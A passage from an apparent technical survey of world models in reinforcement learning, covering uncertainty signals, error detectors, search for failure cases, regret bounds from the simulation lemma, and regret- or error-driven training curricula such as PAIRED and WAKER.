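where $W$ is a constant, set to 2. Evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 1%, and evidence of 2 gives 50%. A penalty pushes $S$ towards zero wherever the training data do not hold it up. Wen and colleagues then turn doubt into trust, roughly $1-u$, and multiply the trust of successive steps, so one poorly supported step lowers the score of everything after it. A one-step measure of disagreement has no such memory.

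### Three signals from a single diffusion model

Hansen and Wang's three signals need no ensemble, extra training or true outcomes. Each targets a different way the model can hallucinate.

The tokenizer round-trip residual decodes the predicted code $\hat z$ into an image, encodes the image again, and measures the change:

$$u_r = \big\| \hat z - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z)) \big\|$$

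The round trip tends to change a code for a garbled scene or an invented object. But the tokenizer handles familiar scenes well, so a code for a wrong but familiar scene probably changes little, and the residual could miss some hallucinations. Even so, after the correction for motion described below, the residual rose from 1.3 on ten tasks from the training set to 3.9 on the ten unseen tasks.

Flow instability uses the denoising process. At every denoising step the network makes a guess $\hat x^{(k)}$ at the clean next code. If the history and action determine what comes next, the guess soon settles. If they give the network little to go on, it keeps moving. With $K$ steps, of which only the second half counts, the signal is

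$$u_f = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=K/2+1}^{K} \big\| \hat x^{(k)} - \hat x^{(k-1)} \big\|$$

Inter-seed variance repeats the whole prediction $N$ times from different random noise, with the same history and action:

$$u_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\| \hat z^{(n)} - \bar z \big\|^2$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the $N$ predictions. Hansen and Wang interpret a large spread as ignorance, but even a perfect diffusion model gives varied answers when the future is random.

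All three signals rise when a lot is happening on the screen, whether or not the model is wrong. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by $m$, the typical change in the latent code from one frame to the next. Suppose a running figure has a raw signal of 0.6 and $m = 0.5$, and a slowly swinging pendulum has a raw signal of 0.3 and $m = 0.1$. The runner has the higher raw signal, but after division it scores 1.2 and the pendulum scores 3, because the pendulum's signal is large for a scene with so little motion.

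To test the signals, Hansen and Wang ran the model on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the 200 training tasks. They compared each signal with the rollout's gain in PSNR over simply repeating the last frame. All three had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in size with this gain, and it was negative, so a higher signal meant a worse rollout. They also measured how well each signal picked out the tasks on which the model ignored its actions, and the tasks on which its rollouts were no better than repeating the last frame. The results are AUROCs:

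| Score | Actions ignored | Rollout no better than repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, divided by motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, divided by motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, divided by motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, undivided | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

Scene motion alone predicts bad rollouts almost as well as the signals do, and slightly better than the round-trip residual, probably because repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves. A still scene lowers the rollout's gain and raises the divided signal even if the model's error stays the same, so some of the 0.80 correlation may come from the division. The signals are clearly better than motion at finding the tasks where the model ignores actions.

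The table compares whole tasks, but a search for training data also has to compare states within a task. Dividing by motion doesn't change how those states rank, because $m$ is a task average and the value for every state is divided by the same number. The best evidence for comparing states within a task comes from the coverage maps described earlier, which plot the residual.

### Training a second network to recognise errors

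A network can learn to recognize a world model's errors from recordings, because recordings contain the true outcomes. Mei and colleagues train a small network, called a probe, on a video model's internal features. During training, each small part of the generated latent video counts as correct ($y=1$) if it lies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the recorded video, and as wrong ($y=0$) otherwise. The probe outputs a confidence $\hat q$ that the part is correct. In one version, its loss is the Brier score, the average of $(\hat q - y)^2$, which is lowest in expectation when the confidence equals the probability that the part is correct. If that probability is 70%, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, and a confidence of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30.

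The probe maps the regions in each frame that are likely to be wrong. This loss makes its confidence estimates accurate in situations like those in the recordings. In unfamiliar situations, their accuracy depends on how well the probe generalises, although Mei and colleagues report that it detected unfamiliar conditions in trials with a real robot arm.

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, avoid error labels altogether. Their network never sees the world model's predictions during training. It learns what real transitions look like, and the method then flags predictions that do not fit. They take a true next state $z_{t+1}$, add noise $\sigma\epsilon$, and train the network $s_\theta$ to point back towards the truth, given the current state $z_t$:

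$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\; \sigma^2 \left\| s_\theta(z_{t+1} + \sigma\epsilon \mid z_t, \sigma) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \right\|^2$$

This is the score from the discussion of denoising, now conditional on the current state. It points from an implausible next state towards plausible ones, and it is longer the further away they are. Its squared length $\|s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1} \mid z_t)\|^2$ therefore measures how implausible a prediction is. The score's length at each of the 196 image patches shows which parts of the prediction are implausible, and adding $\sigma^2 s_\theta$ to the prediction moves it towards a plausible state.

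Alrasheed and colleagues tested this on DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features, in two navigation tasks. They counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median. The AUROC for detecting wrong predictions was 0.80 on Wall, where an agent has to pass through an opening, and 0.69 on the maze task PointMaze. A simple Gaussian model of valid states scored 0.65 and 0.63. Correction lowered the one-step error by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze, though it improved nearly every prediction. With a correction at every step of a rollout on Wall, the error reduction shrank from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth.

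MEND's network does not receive the action, so it cannot detect a plausible prediction that contradicts the action. For example, if the model predicts that the agent moved left when the action was "right", the predicted state is still one the agent could have reached. Models that ignore their actions typically fail this way. Alrasheed and colleagues tried a second detector that infers the action from the predicted transition and compares it with the real one, but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. They explain that DINO-WM's wrong predictions usually still agreed with the action. The detector might do better on a world model that ignores actions. MEND's network also learned only from recorded transitions, so its estimates are probably least reliable in the sparse regions where one needs them most.

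### Searching for failures with few trials

A true outcome remains the only way to be sure that a prediction is wrong, so it makes sense to choose the trials carefully. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, state this as a search problem. The world model is fixed. An input $x$ is any start that the environment accepts, such as a set of positions, a goal or a few opening actions. The search may try at most $B$ inputs and has to return those with the highest risk. For each input in Push-T, they run eight random seeds and average the four largest errors:

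$$R(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \ell_{(i)}(x), \qquad \ell_{(1)} \ge \ell_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge \ell_{(8)}$$

The search also penalises inputs for which little happens, such as those where the agent barely touches the block.

The standard tool for such problems is Bayesian search with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the risk of untried inputs from the results so far. For each input it gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, and the search next tries the input with the highest

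$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

An input can therefore win because it looks risky or because the search knows little about it. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance.

Shi and colleagues' method, BasinLens, takes the four riskiest inputs found so far and lists every legal input that differs from one of them in a single field, such as the block's horizontal position. It adds these to the Gaussian process's 16 best candidates and tries the one with the highest score. Each candidate's score is $a(x)$ plus bonuses for being an edit of a risky input, for being close to one, and for being far from every input already tried.

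In the main experiment, the agent, block and goal each had a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, and each coordinate could take five values. That makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ arrangements, of which 12,016 remained after removing those where the block was too close to the agent or the goal. The world model under test was LeWorldModel, which predicts compact latent states. Each search could try 64 of the remaining arrangements, about 0.5%, and succeeded if it found one with a risk of at least 1.60.

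BasinLens succeeded in 54.7% of 64 runs, the standard Bayesian search in 40.6% and random search in 10.9%. Its advantage over random search is far too large to be luck, but its advantage over the standard search might be, since only BasinLens succeeded in 18 of the paired runs and only the standard search in 9 ($p = 0.061$). With budgets of 16 or 32 trials, the standard search crossed the threshold slightly more often. Other measures at 64 trials favour BasinLens by a small margin. For example, its best find had an average risk of 1.572, against 1.547 for the standard search ($p = 0.0027$).

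One-field edits did not always help. The standard search was marginally better when only a single factor varied, and either random or standard search did best in four studies on Atari games. Shi and colleagues suggest that the edits help when the fields differ in kind and interact, but this is a guess about the cause because the model, task and error measure changed together from one study to the next.

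A search that keeps the highest of many noisy measurements tends to keep some that are high only by chance, so Shi and colleagues re-measured 24 inputs that BasinLens had selected from a smaller grid. On 16 fresh seeds, these inputs had an average risk of 1.311, a real but modest increase over the 1.186 for the environment's default start. The researchers also measured risk at neighbouring inputs, which they reached by moving one field by one grid step. In a grid of 3,510 inputs, the average risk was 1.252 around the eight worst inputs, 0.608 around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. In Push-T, then, the failures that the search found fill small regions and are not isolated points.

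Some failures are easy to see. In the TwoRooms task, changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. In 92 of 900 configurations of Wall, the agent went through the opening, but the model predicted that it would stay on its original side.

Any start that the environment accepts counts as a valid input, however rare it is, and Shi and colleagues did not estimate how often users would meet any of these inputs. The 54.7% is therefore the search's success rate, not the model's failure rate. Random search succeeded 10.9% of the time with 64 tries, which implies that roughly 20 of the 12,016 arrangements reach the threshold. How serious this is for a planner depends on how often it starts from one of those arrangements.

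## Why should reducing the worst error make a model robust?

A search for failures finds situations that the model predicts badly. Most users will never encounter them, and each training example from one of them replaces an example of ordinary play. The case for training on them anyway rests on a theorem that relates a model's worst prediction error to the worst-case regret of the policies people derive from it.

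### Regret and minimax regret

Suppose an agent spends 90% of its episodes in a forest and 10% in a desert, and its designer is choosing between two policies.

| Policy | Score in forest | Score in desert | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 2 |

The regret of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\theta$ is the return it loses there compared with the best policy for that environment, $\pi^*_\theta$:

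$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = V(\pi^*_\theta, \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return. Policy A loses nothing in the forest but 8 points in the desert, where B scores 8. Policy B loses 2 points in the forest and nothing in the desert. A has the better average, but the minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is B. The rule ignores how often each environment comes up, so the choice stands even if the 90% was a bad guess.

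Changing the assumed frequencies doesn't always make the two rules choose the same policy. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) describes a case with five environments. One policy scores 75 in all of them. Five specialists each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, which is different for each specialist. Whatever the frequencies, at least one specialist averages 80 or more, so a policy that fails somewhere always has the best average. The steady policy's regret is at most 25, while each specialist's reaches 100 in the environment where it fails.

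A designer could also maximise the worst score, but that rule works poorly when no policy can do well in some environments. It prefers a policy that scores 0 in two environments to one that scores 100 and −1. An adversary rewarded when the agent scores badly also tends to build mazes with no path to the goal. Using regret, the difference between the best policy's score and the agent's, avoids this because the best policy also fails in an impossible maze, so the difference is zero.

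### From wrong predictions to wrong returns

The world model matters here because the policy comes from it. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh first proved in 2002, bounds the difference between the model's estimate of a policy's return and the true return.

The return weights a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. This is also roughly the horizon, the number of steps that matter to the return.

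The model's error at a state $s$ and action $a$ is the total variation distance (TV) between its distribution over next states, $\hat T$, and the true one, $T$. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. If a pig turns left with probability 0.5 and the model predicts 0.6, the TV is 0.1.

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, use this version of the lemma, where $M$ is the real environment and $\hat M$ the model:

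$$\left| V(\pi,\hat M) - V(\pi, M) \right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \varepsilon(\pi)$$

Here $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the expected TV over the states and actions that $\pi$ reaches inside the model, with later steps discounted.

The proof follows one step at a time. Start the policy in the same state in the model and in reality. The first rewards are equal and cancel. What remains splits into two parts: the model averages future value over slightly wrong next states, and the two values still differ at whatever state comes next. Applying the same split to that second part, over and over, gives a sum of one-step mistakes:

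$$V(\pi,\hat M) - V(\pi,M) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_t,a_t}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\hat T} V - \mathbb{E}_{T} V\Big]$$

The weights $\gamma^{t+1}$ add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. No value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so each bracket is at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying this bound by the sum of the weights gives the lemma. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is squared because a mistake can happen at any step within the horizon and can affect every step after it.

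*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same pattern for a fixed planning horizon. Errors in predicting the next state can lower return in proportion to the square of the horizon's length, but errors in predicting the reward can lower it only in proportion to the length. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods train policies only on imagined rollouts of fewer than ten steps.

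### The bound on regret

Rigter and colleagues wanted to train a world model before anyone knew what task it would serve. The reward function $R$ comes later and could be anything. The environment also varies with some parameters $\theta$, such as the steepness of the terrain. Call the best policy in the real environment $\pi^*$ and the best policy inside the model $\hat\pi$. An agent that trains in imagination ends up with $\hat\pi$, and its regret is $V(\pi^*, M) - V(\hat\pi, M)$. Adding and subtracting what the model predicts for both policies gives

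$$\underbrace{V(\pi^*,M) - V(\pi^*,\hat M)}_{\text{model underrates } \pi^*} + \underbrace{V(\pi^*,\hat M) - V(\hat\pi,\hat M)}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{V(\hat\pi,\hat M) - V(\hat\pi,M)}_{\text{model overrates } \hat\pi}$$

The middle term cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The simulation lemma bounds each of the other two. Regret is therefore at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the sum of two expected errors, one over the states that $\pi^*$ reaches in the model and one over those that $\hat\pi$ reaches.

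Both policies depend on a reward function that nobody has yet. Rigter and colleagues get around this with an exploration policy $\pi^{\text{expl}}$, defined as the policy with the highest expected model error. Neither $\pi^*$ nor $\hat\pi$ can run into more error than that, so for every reward function

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\hat\pi, \theta) \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \varepsilon_\theta(\pi^{\text{expl}})$$

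where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the same expected error in environment $\theta$, measured over latent states. The inequality holds in each environment, so the largest regret in any environment is at most the same constant times the largest error in any environment.

The right-hand side is very different from a training loss. If the recorded players rarely dug under sand, errors in predicting how it falls barely affect the training loss, but a policy that seeks out errors would dig under sand at every opportunity.

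Rigter and colleagues make two assumptions, the first being that one can find the optimal policy inside the model for any reward and environment. They argue that this is reasonable because the policy can practise in the model without limit. If the policy still falls short of the model's optimum by $\eta$, the proof still holds, but the middle term can be as large as $\eta$ and the bound rises by that amount.

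The second assumption, which matters more, is that the encoder turns every history into a latent state containing all the information needed to predict what follows. Some dynamics function over latent states would then reproduce the real returns exactly, so all the error lies in the dynamics. Hansen and Wang's tokenizer broke this assumption when it reconstructed an unseen maze with the walls of a familiar one. A video model also breaks it when it loses information from frames that have left its context window. In both cases, regret could be large even if the dynamics error were zero.

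### What the bound is worth in numbers

Suppose the expected error is 0.01, which would be very good for a world model. The table shows the resulting limit on regret, along with a tighter limit explained below.

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible return | Rigter and colleagues' bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 396 | 99.5 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound guarantees that the agent gets within 3.6 points of the best policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound exceeds 100 points, the most any policy can lose, so it guarantees nothing unless the error is below about 0.0025. This is still a short horizon of about 100 steps, or five seconds in a game with 20 frames a second.

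Part of the problem is slack in the proof. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and using that fact properly halves the constant, which still leaves 198 out of 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found a larger source of waste. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step without end, so after 200 steps it has misplaced 200%. Lobel and Parr track the overlap instead. If the TV is at most $\delta$ everywhere, at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of the probability is still in the right place after $t$ steps, and with exact rewards

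$$\left| V(\pi,\hat M) - V(\pi,M) \right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The last column of the table is double this, because the derivation involves two policies. The comparison slightly favours the newer bound, since it assumes an error of at most 0.01 in every state, whereas the bound from Rigter and colleagues assumes this only on average over the states that the exploration policy reaches.

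Lobel and Parr's bound is as tight as possible, because they give an example that meets it exactly. In the example, the agent stays in one state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The model wrongly predicts a small probability $\delta$, at each step, of moving to a second state that gives no reward and has no exit. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the model values the first state at about 50, when its true value is 100.

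Yet the regret in this example is zero, since the agent has nothing to decide. A wrong estimate reduces return only if it changes which policy looks best. *World Action Planner* (2026), a paper on robots that choose among a set of candidate actions, has a bound with the same structure, in which the loss is at most twice the scaled model error plus the error of the step that ranks the candidates. The factor of two arises for the same reason: the model may underestimate the best candidate and overestimate the one it picks. Errors may also cancel out or affect only things that no reward depends on, such as the shape of a cloud. Actual regret is therefore probably far below the bound, but the theory can't be used to calculate how far.

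The inequality still justifies trying to reduce the worst error. Regret goes to zero as that error does, and the guarantee depends only on the environment where the error is largest, so extra data from any other environment does not improve the guarantee. The inequality is also a reason to measure error under a policy that looks for errors, since low error on recorded play guarantees nothing about policies trained later. But it gives no reason to expect that cutting the worst error by a tenth will improve any particular policy.

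### Two other ways to connect accuracy and regret

One can also keep the ordinary training loss and restrict the policy. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the model's error on states visited by the data-collecting policy limits the gap between imagined and real returns, provided that the new policy stays close to the old one. The new policy may not make any action more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as before, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ allows an increase of about 1%. Such a policy cannot reach the regions where the model is wrong, but it has to improve in many tiny updates, with fresh data for each. Reducing the worst error is the alternative for people who want to use one model for tasks very different from those in the recordings.

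A second theorem runs in the opposite direction, from low regret to an accurate model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a finite, fully visible environment that can pursue any sequence of up to $n$ subgoals. Its success rate is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They prove that one can then recover an estimate of every transition probability $P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

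$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error in estimating a transition probability of 0.5 is at most 0.075. For a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. A capable agent must therefore model common transitions accurately but can have large relative errors on rare ones. Accuracy on every rare transition is sufficient for robustness, but an agent may reach a high success rate without it.

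### "Regret" without a policy

Later papers on world models use "regret" for other quantities. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) defines it as the total prediction loss of a model that learns as it goes, minus the total loss of a fixed comparison model. This is the standard meaning in online learning theory, and it still involves a comparison, but between models rather than policies. The paper proves that this difference grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

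Güzel and colleagues use "latent regret", or "prediction regret", to mean latent prediction error, the root-mean-square difference between predicted and true latent states. They reward an adversarial policy for raising this error, in a scheme that draws on Dennis and colleagues' work, but the formula for latent regret contains no reward from the game and no best policy to compare against.

The first difference from regret is that prediction error isn't measured against the best possible result. Regret is zero in an impossible maze because the best policy fails there too. The equivalent for predictions would be the model's error minus the error of the best possible model. For the code discussed earlier, which is 0 or 1 at random, a fully trained model would then score 0. Its plain prediction error stays at 0.25, so an adversary has a reason to keep returning to that code. Nobody knows the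 best possible error in Minecraft, so Güzel and colleagues cannot subtract it. They lower the priority of trajectories on which the model's error is falling, but random outcomes that no model could predict keep their priority.

The bound of Rigter and colleagues, which links model error to return, also doesn't apply to latent prediction error, because it uses the total variation distance between probability distributions. Suppose the model is certain a diamond will appear one pixel to the left of where it does appear. The latent prediction error is tiny, but the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the model gave the true outcome no probability. Conversely, a uniform change in brightness can produce a large latent error without affecting any decision.

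Delgrange and colleagues' theorem partly solves this problem. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. When the next state is certain, this is the distance between the predicted and the true latent state, which is close to what Güzel and colleagues measure. The theorem requires that nearby latent codes have similar rewards and lead to nearby codes, and Delgrange and colleagues built networks that enforce this. An encoder trained only to compress video is not guaranteed to meet this condition, so for the video models discussed here, the claim that a lower latent prediction error gives better policies rests on experiments.

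### What the worst case costs, and a compromise

Training on the worst cases can raise the average error even when the theory applies. Suppose that 90% of play takes place in a forest and 10% in the Nether, and that there are 100 training episodes to divide between them. After $n$ episodes in an environment, the error is $1/n$ for the forest and $9/n$ for the Nether, which is harder to learn. An even split minimizes the average error at 0.036, with errors of 0.02 in the forest and 0.18 in the Nether. Giving the Nether 90 episodes minimizes the worst-case error. Both errors are then 0.1, so the worst-case error falls by almost half while the average nearly triples.

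Regret itself can make this worse when part of it is irreducible. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent in a T-shaped maze that cannot see which arm holds the goal. It earns 1 for the right arm and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0 on average and its regret is 1, however long it trains. In ordinary mazes it could learn to earn 0.9, so its regret there is never more than 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore ends up showing the agent only T-mazes. The paper's remedy is to hold the agent's behaviour fixed in the highest-regret environments, minimise the largest regret among the rest, and repeat.

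Training only on an environment hand-picked as the hardest also works badly. Rigter and colleagues trained one world model only on the most rugged terrain and another on randomly drawn terrain, then tested walking policies from each on 100 random terrains. Policies from the first model scored 653 on average, and those from the second scored 900. On the ten worst runs, the scores were 543 and 749. The terrain that looks hardest is not always the one where the model's errors hurt the policy most, and a model trained only on that terrain loses accuracy elsewhere. Their method, WAKER, mixes high-error environments with random ones and raised the worst scores without lowering the average.

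The "ten worst runs" are an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a score $Z$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \le q_\alpha\big]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the score that a fraction $\alpha$ of runs fail to beat. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the single worst outcome. If 90 of 100 runs score 0.9, nine score 0.5 and one scores 0, the average is 0.855, the worst case is 0 and the CVaR at 10% is 0.45. Rigter and colleagues report it in place of regret, which they cannot compute without knowing the best possible score on each terrain. The substitute is imperfect, because a terrain that nobody could cross lowers the CVaR but adds no regret.

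In the forest and Nether example, 25 forest episodes and 75 Nether episodes give the lowest mean error over the worst fifth of play, meaning the fifth with the highest errors. The error is then 0.04 in the forest and 0.12 in the Nether, and the average is 0.048. The worst-case error therefore falls by a third, while the average rises by a third.

CVaR can also be written as a contest with an adversary of limited strength, as Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do to train policies on deliberately difficult trajectories from a diffusion model:

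$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\xi(\tau)\, Z(\tau)\big], \qquad 0 \le \xi(\tau) \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi(\tau)] = 1$$

The adversary chooses a weight $\xi$ for each trajectory $\tau$ to minimize the average score, but it cannot multiply any trajectory's probability by more than $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a trajectory that makes up 0.1% of the data can count for at most 1%. Reweighting cannot add trajectories that never occur in the data, so covering them still requires new data.

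## How do curricula choose training environments by model error?

One way to collect the missing trajectories is to choose which environments an agent gathers new data in. An automatic curriculum changes the mix of environments during training. Researchers first built such curricula to train agents, and scored each environment by how badly or unpredictably the agent did there. Later curricula scored environments by a world model's errors, in order to train the model.

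### Curricula that train the agent

PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains three networks together. An adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. Two agents then play the maze: the protagonist, which is the one the designers care about, and an antagonist. Exact regret would require the best policy for every maze, so the antagonist's return $U(\pi^A)$ stands in for the best possible return:

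$$\mathrm{Regret} \approx U(\pi^A) - U(\pi^P)$$

The adversary and the antagonist earn this quantity as their reward, and the protagonist earns its negative.

Suppose that solving a maze gives a reward of 1 minus 0.01 per step, and failing gives 0. Two mazes can be solved only by the antagonist, one in 10 steps and the other in 40. The regrets are 0.9 and 0.6, so the adversary gets a higher reward for the easier maze. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the regret there falls to about zero and the adversary has to build a harder one. The mazes therefore become more difficult without anyone defining difficulty.

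Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on hand-designed mazes that never appeared in training. PAIRED's protagonist solved one, Labyrinth, in 40% of trials and another, Maze, in 18%. Agents trained with domain randomisation, which places the walls at random, solved neither. Agents trained against an adversary that only minimised their score solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze.

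*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) calls PAIRED creative, because its adversary can keep producing new levels without end. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, took a simpler route. A random generator makes the levels, and the method only decides which of them the agent should play again. It scores each level with the temporal-difference (TD) error,

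$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $V$ is the agent's own estimate of its future return. The error is large when a step turns out much better or worse than the agent's estimate. A level's score $S_i$ is the average size of these errors over the latest episode, after a discounted sum over later steps. The chance of replaying level $l_i$ mixes the score with staleness, meaning the time since the agent last played the level:

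$$P(l_i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}, \qquad h(S_i) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(S_i)}$$

Here $c$ counts all episodes so far, $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played level $i$, $\beta$ controls how strongly the ranking matters, and $\rho$ sets the weight given to staleness. For example, if three levels rank first, second and third by score and were last played 1, 4 and 15 episodes ago, their chances of being chosen with $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$ are 50%, 27% and 24%. On score alone, they would be 55%, 27% and 18%.

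The staleness term matters because a level's score reflects the agent as it was when it last played that level. Without it, a level with one low score might never come up again, even after the agent had changed. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, sampling levels by the rank of their scores worked better than sampling them in proportion to the scores. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the rank-and-staleness rule.

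Jiang and colleagues argue that this scoring finds levels at the edge of the agent's ability. If a level is far too hard, the agent expects to fail and does fail, so the error is small. If the agent sometimes succeeds, its estimates are often wrong. They tested the method on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with program-generated levels. It scored significantly higher on unseen levels in 10 of the games than uniform sampling.

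### Generators that aim for difficult environments

A random generator rarely produces a well-structured maze, and a generator trained by reinforcement learning, as in PAIRED, tends to be unstable and to cover a narrow range of environments. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, try to avoid both problems with a diffusion model that generates environments instead of video frames. Their method, ADD, rewards a spread of environments as well as high regret. With $\pi$ as the agent's policy, the ideal probability of environment $\theta$ is then

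$$\Lambda(\theta) \propto \exp\big(\omega\, \mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \theta)\big)$$

For three environments with regrets of 0, 0.5 and 1, and $\omega = 2$, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. A larger $\omega$ concentrates training on the highest-regret environment, and $\omega = 0$ gives domain randomisation.

To sample from this distribution, Chung and colleagues first train the diffusion model on randomly generated environments and then freeze its weights. During generation, they add the gradient of the regret to each denoising step, which pushes the result towards environments that are hard for the current agent. Because this requires a differentiable estimate of regret, they train a second network to predict the distribution of the agent's returns in any environment. They estimate regret as the average of the best predicted returns minus the average of all predicted returns.

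An impossible environment scores zero under this estimate, because the agent's best and average returns there are the same. But a solvable environment in which the agent has always failed also scores zero. Even so, Chung and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on unseen mazes and on rough terrain for a two-legged walker.

*TRACED* (2025) describes two more variants. ACCEL makes small changes, such as moving a block, to levels that had high regret. CENIE fits a density model to the states and actions the agent has already encountered, and prioritizes levels that are novel under that model as well as levels with high regret. Its novelty term is close to a measure of coverage.

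### WAKER: choosing environments by the model's estimated error

Regret and TD errors both require a reward, but Rigter and colleagues used their bound on regret to justify a curriculum that works without one. Their algorithm, WAKER, repeats five steps.

1. Choose an environment. With probability 0.2, draw its parameters at random. Otherwise pick one from those already visited, favouring high estimated error.
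2. Run an exploration policy there for one episode and store the trajectory.
3. Train the world model, a recurrent latent model called DreamerV2, on the stored data.
4. Take stored trajectories, encode them into latent states, and roll out the exploration policy from those states for 15 steps inside the model. Ten small networks each predict the next latent state, and their average disagreement along the rollout is the error estimate for that environment.
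5. Add the estimate to a running average for that environment.

In the main version, WAKER-M, the chance of picking environment $\theta$ in the first step is

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar\delta_\theta - \mathrm{mean}(\bar\delta)}{\eta\;\mathrm{sd}(\bar\delta)}\right)$$

where $\bar\delta_\theta$ is the running average, sd is the standard deviation across environments, and the temperature $\eta$ is 1. An environment one standard deviation above the mean is therefore about 2.7 times as likely as an average one. This has the same form as ADD's distribution, with estimated model error in place of regret.

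WAKER has no staleness term and has less need of one than Prioritized Level Replay, which can update a level's score only by playing the level again. The fourth step of WAKER instead updates an error estimate using the current model and old data. WAKER still needs the random draws, because they are the only way a new environment can enter the list.

Rigter and colleagues tried a second version, WAKER-R, which favours environments where the estimated model error is falling fastest. On rough terrain, it sampled all environments about equally for the first two million steps and then moved to steep, complex ones, whereas WAKER-M moved to complex terrain after 0.3 million steps.

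#### Results against domain randomisation

The experiments used four simulated domains with image observations. In two, a walking or hopping robot crosses terrain of varying height and roughness. In the other two, a point-shaped robot or a small car pushes coloured blocks to goal regions, and the size of the arena and the number and colour of the blocks vary. Each training run collected seven to eight million steps without rewards. Rigter and colleagues then trained policies for 14 tasks entirely inside each finished world model.

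The table compares WAKER-M with domain randomisation (DR) on one task from each domain, with scores averaged over five training runs. The worst-case score is the mean of the worst 10 runs in 100 random environments. The unseen environments had one more block than any in training, or terrain with sharper peaks. Block-pushing scores are the share of blocks in the right place, and the other scores are total rewards.

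| Task | Worst case, DR | Worst case, WAKER-M | Average, DR | Average, WAKER-M | Unseen, DR | Unseen, WAKER-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, sort | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
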